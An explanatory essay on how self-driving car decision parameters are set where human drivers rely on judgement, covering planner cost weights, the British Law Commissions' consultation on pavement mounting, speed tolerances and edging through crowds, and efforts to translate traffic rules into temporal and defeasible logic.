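# Specifying what a self-driving car may do where human drivers use judgement

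## Why written road rules do not settle what a driver may do

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human monitoring it. Driverless taxis in several American and Chinese cities run on such systems. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to drive. An ODD might cover motorways only, one city, speeds under 12 km per hour, or any weather except snow. These examples come from the summary of *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission paper that opened a review of British driving law in 2018.

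Within its ODD, the ADS has to do everything a driver does. Drivers cross a line to get round a stopped van, pull onto a kerb to let an ambulance by, or creep forward through a crowd. Some of these actions are lawful and others break a rule that nobody minds being broken, but most drivers could not say which are which. The makers of an ADS have to be more precise, because they must set the software's limits before the journey starts.

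### How an ADS chooses a manoeuvre

Designs differ, but a textbook self-driving system repeats five steps several times a second. First, software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is around the vehicle, such as a stationary van 25 metres ahead. Second, prediction software estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. Third, a planner generates candidate trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at each moment. For the van, these might include stopping behind it, passing it at 15 mph, or passing it half a metre wider at 10 mph. Fourth, the planner scores all the trajectories and picks the best. Fifth, the vehicle follows that trajectory until the next cycle replaces it.

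The legal trouble sits mostly in the scoring. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum of things the designers want to avoid:

cost = a × (seconds of delay) + b × (1 if the path crosses the line, otherwise 0) + c × (estimated probability of a collision)

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1, b = 30 and c = 1,000,000. If passing the van adds 4 seconds, crosses the line and carries an estimated 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision, its total penalty is 4 + 30 + 10 = 44. Waiting behind the van adds a penalty of 1 per second and is assumed to carry no risk, so the ADS will pass if it expects the van to stay for more than 44 seconds. If b is raised to 300, the ADS will pass only if it expects the van to stay for more than 314 seconds, which is over five minutes.

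The weights a, b and c are decision parameters, meaning numbers, thresholds or rankings that fix what the ADS may do. Other parameters apply earlier, such as how sure the software must be that the van is parked before it plans on that basis. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports one developer's explanation that a vehicle has to weigh the "costs" of each option, and that the cost of hitting a human would usually be "astronomical" compared with the cost of leaving the road. That is surely right, but a planner of this kind needs a specific figure, which somebody has to choose.

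Some developers now replace several or all of these steps with a neural network that learns from recorded driving. The same choices are still made, but through the selection of training examples and whatever the training rewards, where an outsider will find them harder to identify.

### Rules, standards and the park

Why not take the figures from the law? Sometimes a developer can. Lawyers call a requirement a rule if its content is fixed in advance, and a standard if somebody settles its content case by case. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official British guide for road users, has both within a few pages. Entry 124 forbids drivers to exceed the speed limit, which is 30 mph on most lit streets in England and Scotland. Entry 144 forbids them to drive "without due care and attention". (The Code calls all its numbered entries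 rules, whichever sort they are.)

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content is set before people act, from a standard, whose content is set afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the court that later judges what they did. Kaplow treats detail as a separate question, since either kind of law can be simple or elaborate.

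His point about timing matters a great deal for an ADS. A human can drive with "due care" in mind and hear from a magistrate months later what it required, but a planner needs numbers to score trajectories while it is driving. So the engineer who codes "due care" is writing a rule where Parliament chose not to. This leaves the developer with the work that Parliament saved itself, and with a good deal of lawmaking power.

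Rules also leave some cases unsettled, although they look more definite to a programmer. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) gives the classic example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly bans a motor car, but it is unclear whether it bans a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words their "open texture". Everyone classifies the plain cases the same way, but the wording does not settle the borderline cases, so someone has to choose.

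It is not always clear when a road rule applies. The Highway Code forbids drivers to overtake the vehicle nearest a pedestrian crossing when it has stopped to give way to pedestrians. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission say this ban does not necessarily apply if the vehicle is a bus that has broken down on the crossing. A program that treated every stopped vehicle at a crossing alike would wait behind the bus until it was towed away. The commissions also imagine an engineer asking a lawyer to define "vehicle" in a rule banning vehicles from a park. The lawyer suggests "any wheeled conveyance used to transport a person". The engineer concludes that pushchairs are banned, but the lawyer says they obviously are not.

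A longer definition, which an engineer would naturally ask for, does not solve the problem Hart described. People who make rules, he wrote, cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Until the toy car turns up, nobody has settled how much of the park's quiet to give up for a child's pleasure. A definition precise enough to decide the case beforehand decides it "in the dark". A legislator could provide for everything only in a world with a finite number of features, all of them known.

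By defining an ODD, a manufacturer is in effect trying to find such a world by limiting the roads and weather in which the ADS drives. This does help, since an ADS that drives only on motorways will meet very few pushchairs. But the manufacturer still does not control what other people do on the permitted roads, and vans stop on every kind of city street.

Hart also thought that killing suits a rule, because very few circumstances change our minds about it and we can list them as exceptions. He thought care in traffic does not suit one. He observed that stopping, looking and listening sacrifices almost nothing unless the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. Crossing a solid line seems to fall somewhere between the two. It is easy to identify, as a rule requires, but quite ordinary circumstances change what we think of it.

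The solid-line rule is clearly worded, so the difficulty it raises is not one of open texture. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) distinguishes two problems that the park example tends to run together, words that are unclear at the edges and clear words that produce a bad result. To illustrate the second, Schauer prefers an example from Hart's critic Lon Fuller, in which a station forbids sleeping to stop people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. He was asleep on any reading of the word, so he broke the rule.

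A rule against crossing a line in the road is more like the rule against sleeping in the station than the rule against vehicles in the park, because it is clear whether a tyre is over the paint. If the law simply banned crossing, a driver stuck behind a broken-down van would be in the same position as the sleeper, with a clear rule producing a bad result. An engineer might draft a sharper definition for an unclear word, but a clear word with a bad result needs an exception from someone with the authority to grant it.

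### Where human drivers get their latitude

Some exceptions are written into the rules, where a developer can look them up. British orders that create bus lanes let other vehicles enter "for so long as may be necessary to avoid an accident", and the rule on solid lines has its own list of exceptions.

Vague terms such as "safe", "necessary" and "reasonable consideration" give a different sort of freedom, because they leave the decision to the driver, subject to correction by a court. They appear in rules as well as standards. The bus-lane exception, for example, has fixed wording, but applying it still depends on somebody's view of what was necessary.

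Written road rules also have tacit exceptions, which drivers, police or courts accept although no text grants them. The Highways Act 1835 makes it an offence in England to drive wilfully on a footpath and, unlike a similar later Act, contains no explicit exceptions. Yet the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission believe no prosecutor would use it against a driver who swerved onto an apparently empty pavement to avoid a child. Similarly, British police guidance generally treats a fixed penalty for speeding as appropriate only from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit.

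Drivers have no right to rely on tacit exceptions to road rules. English judges have been wary of any general defence of necessity, partly because it would invite defendants to claim that they had reasonably chosen the lesser of two evils. A driver who breaks a rule for a good reason relies on an official to look at the facts afterwards and take no action. That works tolerably well for one person and one incident, but a developer who codes the same departure approves it in writing, beforehand, for every vehicle in the fleet. It is far from obvious that an official's discretion can extend to such a policy.

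### The blocked-lane case

Suppose a van is stationary in a driver's lane on a two-way British road. Double white lines run down the middle, the line nearer the driver is solid, and there is no room to pass the van without crossing it.

Passing the van need not be an offence in Britain. *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, a part of the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, lists eight situations in which a driver may cross the line "if it is safe to do so and if necessary to do so", including to pass a stationary vehicle. Where a country's law has no such clause, a driver who does the same relies on an unwritten exception.

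The text therefore permits the crossing, but the permission depends on two words that the paragraph does not define. Official guidance does not define them either. The Highway Code allows the crossing if necessary, "provided the road is clear", while *Road markings*, a government guide to the signs, refers to a stationary vehicle "blocking the lane". These are different tests. If an oncoming car is half a mile away, the road is not strictly clear, though passing may be quite safe. A van with two wheels on the verge is stationary but may not block the lane. It is also unclear whether passing is necessary when the van's driver will be back in a minute. With the weights in the invented formula above, the car would pass after 44 seconds, although nobody had asked a lawyer whether passing was necessary by then.

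Consider what a careful human checks before pulling out.

The driver wants to know whether the van is parked or queuing. The last vehicle in a traffic jam is also stationary, and the regulation's wording does not distinguish it from a stopped delivery van. A driver who pulls out to pass it may find ten more cars in front of it and no gap to return to. No rule sets out how to tell the difference. Unlit brake lights are weak evidence that the van is parked, because the Highway Code says drivers in a stationary queue should take their foot off the brake once the traffic behind has stopped. Hazard lights suggest an obstruction, but drivers do not have to use them. So she looks for an empty driver's seat, an open rear door, a man with a parcel or an empty road beyond the van. The law on stopping is also a faint hint. On a road with these markings, a van may stop to load or to let passengers on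 and off, so one that has stopped lawfully will often move again soon.

She also wants to know whether the oncoming lane is clear and will stay clear for long enough. The texts do mention this check, but they give no distance. If she needs 30 metres to pull out, pass and return at 15 mph, the manoeuvre takes about four and a half seconds. An oncoming car at 60 mph covers 120 metres in that time, so a car 150 metres away when she starts would meet her just as she got back into her lane. She has to judge how much to add to 150 metres for safety. This margin matters more here than on most roads, because highway authorities use double white lines mainly where drivers cannot see far ahead. If a bend hides everything beyond 100 metres, she has to decide whether to pull out when the stretch she can see is empty.

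A driver passing a stopped van also checks whether someone is about to step out, perhaps the van's driver or a child hidden by its bonnet. The Highway Code advises drivers to try to anticipate what pedestrians might do and warns that those looking the other way may walk into the road. It does not mention passing a van in that advice, or say how slowly to go or how wide a gap to leave. If an oncoming driver flashes his headlights as if to wave her through, the Code tells her not to assume that he means it and to use her own judgement.

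All three checks concern things she cannot see directly: an intention, a stretch of road beyond a bend, and a person behind a van. She deals with them by glancing, waiting a moment, edging out for a better view and sometimes giving up. An ADS can do versions of all this, but only after someone has specified how probable it must be that the van is parked, how many seconds of clear road are enough, and how slowly it must pass the van's front bumper.

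In 2018 FiveAI, a British developer of self-driving software, asked for a machine-readable Digital Highway Code that would spell out, among other things, "when and how exactly can a vehicle cross a centre dividing line". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission accepted that such a code might be desirable but thought it would be extremely difficult to produce, because its drafters would have to write down exceptions that are now left to common sense, personal value judgements and prosecutors' discretion.

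The difficulty has three parts, each needing its own answer. Somebody must turn the checks into decision parameters, and it could be a legislature, a regulator, the developer, or members of the public whose choices the developer records. The parameters need a form that a planner can use, such as a logical formula, a ranking, a distance, a limit on risk, or an instruction to stop and ask a person. People other than the developer also need a test of whether the result is acceptable. The obvious candidate is the benchmark in British law, "what a careful and competent driver would do", but careful drivers like the one behind the van have never had to state their judgement in seconds.

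## Three cases in which careful drivers depart from the rules

In November 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, invited views from anyone interested. They asked whether an automated driving system (ADS) should do three things that careful drivers sometimes do: mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit by the small margin that police usually overlook, and edge forward through pedestrians. The commissions had no settled view on any of these and described themselves as "dipping our toes in the water".

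The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission received 178 responses, running to more than 2,600 pages, and published an analysis in June 2019. Developers and manufacturers, lawyers, private individuals, and transport researchers and consultants each supplied between 15% and 18% of the responses. The respondents were self-selected, and an association with thousands of members counted the same as one individual. The arguments in the responses are therefore more useful than the totals, which are a poor guide to what the British public thinks.

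### Mounting the pavement

Two overlapping laws forbid driving on the pavement. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath without lawful authority, which the commissions take to include a roadside pavement. Section 34(4) excuses a driver who proves that he did it for the purpose of "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency". Section 72 of the Highway Act 1835 also forbids it but has no such exception, so a driver in England with a complete defence under the 1988 Act is in theory still guilty under the 1835 Act. The courts have said very little about how far the emergency exception extends, mainly because prosecutors bring only the cases they think appropriate.

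The commissions gave three reasons why a careful driver might mount a kerb in town: to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass, or to get by an oncoming vehicle in a narrow street. Swerving to miss a child fits the exception well. A driver who makes way for an ambulance is arguably acting to save life, though it is harder to say that of one who makes way for a police car chasing a burglar. The Highway Code advises drivers making way for emergency vehicles to "avoid mounting the kerb" but does not forbid it. In the narrow street, nobody's life is normally at stake, so the driver relies entirely on a tacit exception.

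Of the 124 people and organisations that answered the pavement question, 70 expressly supported letting an ADS mount the kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle, 64 to avoid a collision and 46 to keep traffic flowing. Speed probably explains why making way had more support than avoiding a collision. A car making way can creep over the kerb after a good look, but a car avoiding a child goes up at whatever speed it is doing. Some of the disagreement about pavement driving was also about speed. Brake, a road-safety charity, answered "Never" to pavement driving in general but accepted it for emergency vehicles if the developer could show that the car did it slowly and safely. A bus operators' body suggested a limit of about 5 km per hour.

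A flat ban on mounting the pavement would also be harder to draft than its supporters assumed. Cars cross pavements to reach driveways and to enter side roads where the footway continues across the junction, and an ADS that followed the ban literally could do neither. In some villages it is also hard to tell where the pavement is.

Most supporters argued that an ADS should have the same options as a human driver. The commissions saw a parallel in public law, which does not let officials apply a policy so rigidly that they ignore the facts of a case. An ADS that could never leave the road would be similarly rigid, though the commissions admitted that the analogy was far from exact.

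A self-driving car given the same options as a human driver may not understand the scene as well. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a charity, doubted that an ADS could assess the road and the pavement quickly or accurately enough. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, added that people might step out of buildings or gardens beyond the sensors' field of view, and that a car bouncing up a kerb might be difficult to control. These are serious objections to a particular system, but they weaken as sensors and prediction improve. Volvo allowed for this in its proposal, writing that the pavement should be in the ODD only if the car can resolve the conflicts that mounting it could create.

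The comparison also makes the human driver seem more careful than he is, since a driver who swerves with half a second's warning has not checked the pavement either. The law is lenient with him partly because he had no time to think, but a developer deciding the same question at a desk does have time.

### Braking or swerving

Suppose a child runs out too suddenly for the car to stop. The commissions wrote that a human driver's first priority is to avoid the child, and that failing to swerve could even amount to careless or dangerous driving. Some developers told them that if swerving would break a road rule, an ADS should only brake. The vehicle would then have obeyed all the rules, and its developer would incur no liability. One stakeholder said that nobody expects a tram to leave its rails to avoid a person on the track.

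The tram is a poor comparison because, unlike a tram, a car can swerve. The commissions answered the argument that following the rules is always enough by citing a United Nations resolution on automated vehicles, under which an ADS should "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users. The resolution refutes that argument, but it does not show that the car should swerve, because braking hard is also a way of tolerating someone's error.

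The better argument for braking is that swerving rarely helps. Transport Systems Catapult argued, citing earlier research, that swerving would very rarely be best on urban roads with a 30 mph limit, and perhaps on 40 mph roads too. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation thought most road users would never need to swerve onto a pavement in a lifetime of driving. If they are right, a ban on swerving would cause few deaths and would let people walk on the pavement without worrying about driverless cars. But cars in a large fleet will still occasionally meet a situation that most drivers never do, so the developer has to choose a response.

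As the commissions read the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person whose own fault caused the accident would be unlikely to recover compensation, while a bystander struck by a swerving car might well have a claim. A developer worried about claims therefore has a reason to make the car brake rather than swerve, even where swerving is more likely to save a life.

Better data would not settle every disagreement about what an ADS should do, because people can agree on every probability and still want opposite actions. Suppose that a motorcyclist loses control on a bend and slides into the car's path. Braking alone leaves a 1-in-5 chance of killing him, and swerving carries a 1-in-500 chance of killing somebody on the pavement whom the sensors have missed. A planner that minimises expected deaths will swerve, and will still do so if research shows that the second figure should be 1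 in 50. Somebody who believes that a car must not endanger a bystander to save the person who created the danger will want it to brake in both cases.

### Exceeding the speed limit

The commissions described an American experiment by Shay and colleagues which suggests that even a speed limit is harder to program than it looks. A person drove for just over an hour, aiming to keep to the limit, while a computer recorded the speed. Fifty-two programmers then wrote code to count the offences in the recording. Some had instructions to apply the letter of the law, some its intent, and some had further guidelines. Their totals ranged from 0 to 932. Much of the difference came from how much leeway each programmer allowed and how they separated one offence from the next. If a car drifts above a 30 mph limit twenty times in a mile, one programmer might count twenty offences and another a single long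 one.

British police usually penalise speeding from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Association of Chief Police Officers set out the thresholds in guidelines for officers (ACPO, 2013), and its successor, the National Police Chiefs' Council, still uses them. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (Hatton, 2025) lists them with the error allowed for speed-measuring devices.

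| Speed limit | Limit plus device error | Speed at which a course or fixed penalty normally starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 22 mph | 24 mph |
| 30 mph | 32 mph | 35 mph |
| 40 mph | 42 mph | 46 mph |
| 50 mph | 52 mph | 57 mph |
| 60 mph | 62 mph | 68 mph |
| 70 mph | 73 mph | 79 mph |

About 60 of the 123 respondents thought an ADS should never exceed the speed limit. A similar number would allow it to exceed the limit in some circumstances, within the police tolerance, and nobody wanted it to go markedly faster. IAM RoadSmart, a charity that trains drivers, took the first view in *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), writing that "automated vehicles should never break the speed limit".

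Opponents of a tolerance treated it as an allowance for error. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, told the commissions that it existed to cover inaccurate old speedometers and moments of human inattention, neither of which applies to an ADS. PACTS attributed it to the limits of police equipment and a policy of concentrating on more serious offences. The table supports PACTS's explanation better. At 30 mph, device error accounts for 2 mph of the 5 mph tolerance and policy for the other 3 mph. The policy part can also change. The Metropolitan Police used to allow 10% plus 3 mph but cut this to 10% plus 2 mph, according to Auto Express' *UK speed camera tolerances*.

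A policy of not prosecuting is not permission to speed. ACPO stated that its guidance did not affect whether a driver had broken the law, and officers may prosecute at speeds below the threshold, which might be appropriate near a school, for example. The threshold exists because courts and police have limited time and a penalty for a trivial slip seems harsh. Bangham, a police chief, wrote in *Road enforcement must be proportionate but the limit is the limit* that pursuing drivers who were 1 mph over would be neither proportionate nor achievable. These are not good reasons for a developer to design a car to aim for 35 mph.

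Transport Systems Catapult feared that any tolerance would "effectively become the new limit", because manufacturers would compete to offer faster journeys. The police say this has already happened with human drivers. Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers know they are unlikely to face any action below 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The effect on an ADS could be stronger, because a planner that penalises every second of delay, like the one in the invented formula earlier, will choose 35 mph wherever that speed adds no other penalty. To prevent this, the developer would have to allow the higher speed only for particular reasons and make the car return to 30 mph when the reason had passed.

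An extra 5 mph matters when a car has to brake. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one at 30 mph and the other at 35, the faster car is still moving at about 18 mph when it reaches the place where the slower one stopped, because the energy that the brakes must remove rises with the square of the speed.

Support for speeding depended on the reason. In January 2019 the RAC, a motoring organisation, asked 2,201 motorists on its opinion panel about three reasons, each time with the car staying within the police tolerance. Of these motorists, 68% supported speeding to keep traffic flowing, 75% to avoid overly sharp braking at the start of a lower limit, and 85% for safety. The sample was much larger than the consultation's, but it excluded people who only walk or cycle. The 85% supported speeding "in the interests of safety", but the result does not show how often speeding serves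 that purpose.

The contractor Amey gave the commissions the example of a car overtaking a 56 mph lorry on a two-lane motorway. The car detects another lorry broken down in the outside lane and speeds up to get past in time. Suppose the car must gain 40 metres on the moving lorry before it can pull in. It needs about 200 metres of road at a steady 70 mph and about 137 at 79 mph, so the extra speed helps only if the broken-down lorry is between those two distances ahead. But a car braking firmly from 70 mph can stop in about 70 metres, so in all those cases it could slow down and drop in behind the moving lorry, provided nothing was following too closely. PACTS said developers should program the ADS to avoid such situations, and that looks right for this example. Goodwin went further and called the idea that speeding makes overtaking safer a "folk myth". That seems too strong, because a tailgating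 vehicle could rule out braking.

The case for slowing gradually after entering a lower limit is weaker for an ADS than for a human, who may see the sign late. An ADS with an accurate map can slow down before the limit changes. A temporary limit at roadworks may not be on the map, so allowing the ADS to exceed it briefly is easier to defend. Even PACTS, which opposed speeding on safety, ethical and legal grounds, accepted "minor, short term variations" caused by factors such as gradients.

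The traffic-flow argument is that differences in speed between vehicles contribute to collisions. Transport Canada cited research to this effect, and thought it arguable that an ADS in mixed traffic should have 5 to 10 km per hour of leeway above the speed limit. The insurer Zurich pointed to better safety on the A9, a trunk road in Scotland, after the speed limit for lorries there was raised from 40 to 50 mph. Because the limit itself changed, the A9 is a precedent for changing a speed limit that does not suit the road, and gives little support for letting a car exceed one.

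### Edging through pedestrians

No precise rule governs a car that creeps into a crowd, but a driver who does it badly may be guilty of careless or inconsiderate driving, or of dangerous driving, which are offences defined by standards. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, contains a narrower ban on cutting across troop columns, supervised lines of schoolchildren and other processions. British law has never had a general offence of jaywalking, so the people in the way are usually entitled to be there.

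On a busy shopping street, a driver with right of way may roll forward very slowly, and people move because the car might otherwise touch them. A car that always stops can't get through this way. In one trial that the commissions cited, pedestrians knowingly obstructed driverless minibuses about once every three hours. Charles Fox, a researcher who models such encounters with game theory, argued that a vehicle posing no threat at all would make no progress.

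Of the 125 who answered this question, about 60 were strongly against edging and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. The commissions wrote in the summary of their analysis that a majority thought edging would never be acceptable if it introduced any chance of injury. The published counts do not show a majority, since 60 of 125 is 48%, though some of the remaining 35 or so may have objected in milder terms.

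The wording of the question probably made respondents more opposed to edging forward. The commissions asked about edging such that a pedestrian who stayed put "faces some chance of being injured". A respondent could reject that and still allow a car to roll forward at walking pace and stop half a metre short of anyone. FiveAI replied that a car might edge through a crowd in perfect safety, so coming close to people was a separate matter from injuring them. The consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately allowing contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging if the sensors could stop the car before it touched anyone.

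Many of the practical objections concerned people who cannot get out of the way. Amey suggested an alarm like a reversing lorry's, but a deaf pedestrian will not hear it, and a blind one may hear it without knowing which way to move. Other respondents objected to the car having any claim to the space. John Parkin, a professor of transport engineering, wrote that driverless vehicles in cities should be "subservient to the needs of people", and that edging would give them rights equal to or greater than a human's. But the law firm Mills & Reeve thought it reasonable for people to expect some possibility of injury if they step in front of a vehicle when they should not.

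The commissions supplied the hardest example. A group of pedestrians blocks the road because somebody is lying injured in the middle of it. A careful driver who would creep through Saturday shoppers must stop here and stay stopped, although the two crowds may look much alike from the car. Both have people a metre or two ahead, some with their backs turned and some waving, and the injured person may be hidden behind the others' legs. Bystanders would probably shout at the car, but shouting doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because people also shout at cars that push through shoppers.

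The Freight Transport Association proposed a rule that would help here, which allows edging where pedestrians are moving and can get past the vehicle, but not where they are standing still. People gathered round a casualty mostly stand still, so the car would wait. It would also wait for a bus queue that had spilled off the kerb, but that delay matters much less than running over somebody on the ground. Passers-by will walk round the group as well, so a developer must still decide how much movement is enough to allow edging. Many respondents preferred the ADS to hand such cases to a person in the vehicle, but a driverless taxi may not have one. IAM RoadSmart thought good research might eventually yield design parameters for edging, though not soon.

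Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Engineers can test whether sensors detect a man in a doorway, and researchers can study how often swerving would have prevented a death. But Parkin's objection would still apply even if the car never touched anyone, and PACTS would still oppose speeding even if the car measured its speed perfectly. The commissions concluded that adapting the road rules raised policy questions that the public cared about, as well as the technical problem of turning broad standards into determinate rules. They quoted Driverless Futures, a university research project, which had told them that choosing the parameters would be neither value-free nor objective.

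## Translating traffic law into formal logic

A developer might try to take these parameters from traffic law instead of choosing them. Somebody then has to rewrite the law in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check whether a drive obeys it. The idea is older than self-driving cars. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, mentions that Den Haan modelled a small part of Dutch traffic law in the 1990s, partly to help people draft legislation.

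Translators choose a legal text, define its terms as things a car can measure, combine the terms into a formula, and check the car's behaviour against it. Maierhofer and colleagues followed much the same steps for Germany's motorway rules in 2020. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) still calls the 2020 procedure a touchstone.

### From a stop sign to a formula

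The result of a translation depends partly on which text is translated. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) uses Rule 171 of the British Highway Code as an example. The rule tells a driver who has stopped at a stop sign to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". The regulation behind the sign, *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, is more specific. It forbids crossing the line in a way that is likely to endanger anyone, or that makes another driver change speed or course to avoid an accident. An engineer will probably prefer the test of whether another driver has to change speed or course, because software can estimate whether an approaching car would have to brake.

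A guide for the public may also leave out exceptions. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, on solid double white lines, gives fewer grounds for crossing than the eight in the regulations. In 1968 the trade magazine Commercial Motor told readers that they could cross to avoid an accident or because of circumstances outside their control, but Rule 129 mentions neither ground. An ADS programmed from that rule alone could not cross the line even to prevent a crash.

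The translator next defines the predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "stopped at the line". "Stopped" might be defined as a speed below 0.1 metres per second, since speed sensors rarely read exactly zero. The test for whether other drivers change speed needs a figure too, because the translator must decide whether lifting a foot off the accelerator counts.

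Many road rules concern the order of events, so translators write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. "Always p" is true of a drive if p holds at every moment, and "eventually p" is true if p holds at some moment. "p until q" is true if p holds at every moment before q does. The duty to stop becomes:

(not over the line) until (stopped at the line)

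The standard "until" also requires the second event to happen. A car that turns into a driveway just before the junction never stops at the line, so it violates this formula but not the law. A weaker "until" drops that requirement, but the translator has to notice that this rule needs the weaker version.

"Eventually" causes a different problem. Under the Highway Code, drivers on a two-lane dual carriageway should move back to the left-hand lane after overtaking, when it is safe. If the formula requires only that the car eventually returns, a car that stays out for 40 miles can still satisfy it. Metric temporal logic, which Maierhofer and colleagues used, attaches times to the operators. A formula could then require the car to return within 10 seconds of a safe gap opening, although the Code contains no such number. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch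 and Knoll (2020) wrote their rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, the basic version without clock times, and evaluated them on a public dataset. They complained that traffic rules are "fuzzy and not well defined".

A developer can run the finished formula as a monitor, a program that reads a recording or live feed of a drive and reports violations. The planner can also use the formula as a constraint, discarding any candidate trajectory that breaks it. This second use is harder because the planner must predict events that a monitor can check in its data, such as whether another driver braked.

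According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022), Rizaldi and colleagues wrote German overtaking rules in linear temporal logic and verified the result with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. Such a proof can show that a monitor applies its formulas correctly, or that obeying them prevents certain collisions under stated assumptions, but not that the formulas mean what the German rules mean. Experts still translated the rules by hand, as Zin and colleagues point out.

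### Scoring a speed trace

Basic temporal logic shows only whether a trajectory complies with a rule. If every available trajectory breaks the rule, a planner also has to identify the one that breaks it least. Signal temporal logic makes this possible because each predicate compares a measured signal, such as speed, with a number. The formula therefore has a score, called its robustness, which is positive when the drive complies and negative when it does not.

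Suppose a car in a 30 mph zone records its speed once a second.

| Time | Speed | Margin (30 minus speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 27 mph | 3 |
| 1 second | 29 mph | 1 |
| 2 seconds | 31 mph | −1 |
| 3 seconds | 28 mph | 2 |

The rule is "always (speed ≤ 30)", and "always" takes the lowest margin:

robustness = min(3, 1, −1, 2) = −1

The car broke the limit by 1 mph at its fastest. Had it peaked at 29 mph, the score would have been +1. Every reading could then have been wrong by almost 1 mph without changing the verdict, which is why the score is called "robustness". "Eventually" takes the highest margin instead of the lowest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. With these few operations, software can score a long formula about as easily as a short one.

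Using this score also means implicitly choosing to ignore how often a car speeds and for how long, which few magistrates would think right. A car that touches 31 mph for one second has the same robustness as a car that holds 31 mph for an hour, because the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment. The formula therefore avoids the question of how to count offences, on which the programmers in the American speeding experiment disagreed.

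Combining rules with "and" raises a second difficulty, because "and" takes the smaller of two margins even when they are in different units. If a car is 2 mph under the speed limit and half a metre further from a cyclist than it needs to be, the result is 0.5. Somebody has to decide how many miles per hour are worth a metre, and no traffic law specifies this. It is the same kind of decision as setting the weights in a planner's cost formula.

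### Exceptions, duties and permissions

Ordinary logic handles exceptions poorly. If a program contains both "crossing the line is forbidden" and "crossing the line is permitted", it contains a contradiction, from which ordinary logic allows any conclusion to be derived. Defeasible logic avoids this by letting a rule's conclusion stand only until a stronger rule defeats it. The stronger rule is usually the more specific one or the one with higher legal authority.

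People who translate traffic law into logic often combine temporal logic with deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. A temporal formula can describe a drive in which the car never crosses the line, while a deontic formula can express that crossing is forbidden. The prohibition remains true after the car has crossed, so the software can still work out what the car ought to do next.

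In Prakken's example from Dutch law, drivers must keep to the right, but they need not do so in a motorway traffic jam, and an authorised official can order them to do something else. The jam rule overrides the general rule because it is more specific, and the official's order overrides both because another article gives such orders priority. A translator can keep the three rules as drafted and add a ranking, or a program can convert them into a single rule that includes the exceptions: keep right unless there is a motorway jam or an official signals otherwise.

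Prakken leans towards the second method when engineers build compliance in beforehand or train the car to comply. With it, they can link a piece of driving behaviour to one rule without working through the whole hierarchy each time. However, converting a rule this way means treating its list of exceptions as complete. Hart's argument about unforeseen cases applies to such a list, since the drafters of the Dutch articles never claimed to have thought of every exception.

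Bhuiyan and colleagues used a defeasible deontic logic for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. According to Collenette and colleagues, Bhuiyan's team simulated overtaking scenarios, supplied the logic with facts about the surroundings, tested whether it could determine when overtaking was safe, and had experts interpret the simulations. This is a good way to test a translation, although it makes the experts' judgement the standard for the formula.

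Collenette and colleagues took a simpler approach to the whole British code. They analysed 307 rules by hand, left out those irrelevant to a self-driving car (such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility), and split others into parts. The result was 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then statements. Each rule lists beliefs and intentions, and applies when the car has all of them and the context, either "standard" or "emergency", matches. The program then returns actions labelled "must" or "should", and the car's own software decides what to do.

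One of their examples shows how easily a translation can go wrong. In seriously reduced visibility, the British code requires headlights and says drivers "may also use" fog lights. The Prolog version returns "must" for headlights and "should" for fog lights, which turns a permission into a recommendation. The error is harmless here, but neither label can express a permission, and rule 129 is largely about permission.

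### Rule 129 and the stopped van

Besides passing a stationary vehicle, rule 129 lets drivers cross the solid line to enter premises or a side road, or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. The blocked-lane case needs only the exception for stationary vehicles, and the translation is short:

1. IF the line nearer the car is solid, THEN crossing it is forbidden.
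2. IF the vehicle ahead is stationary AND passing it requires crossing the line AND the road is clear, THEN crossing is permitted.
3. Rule 2 defeats rule 1.

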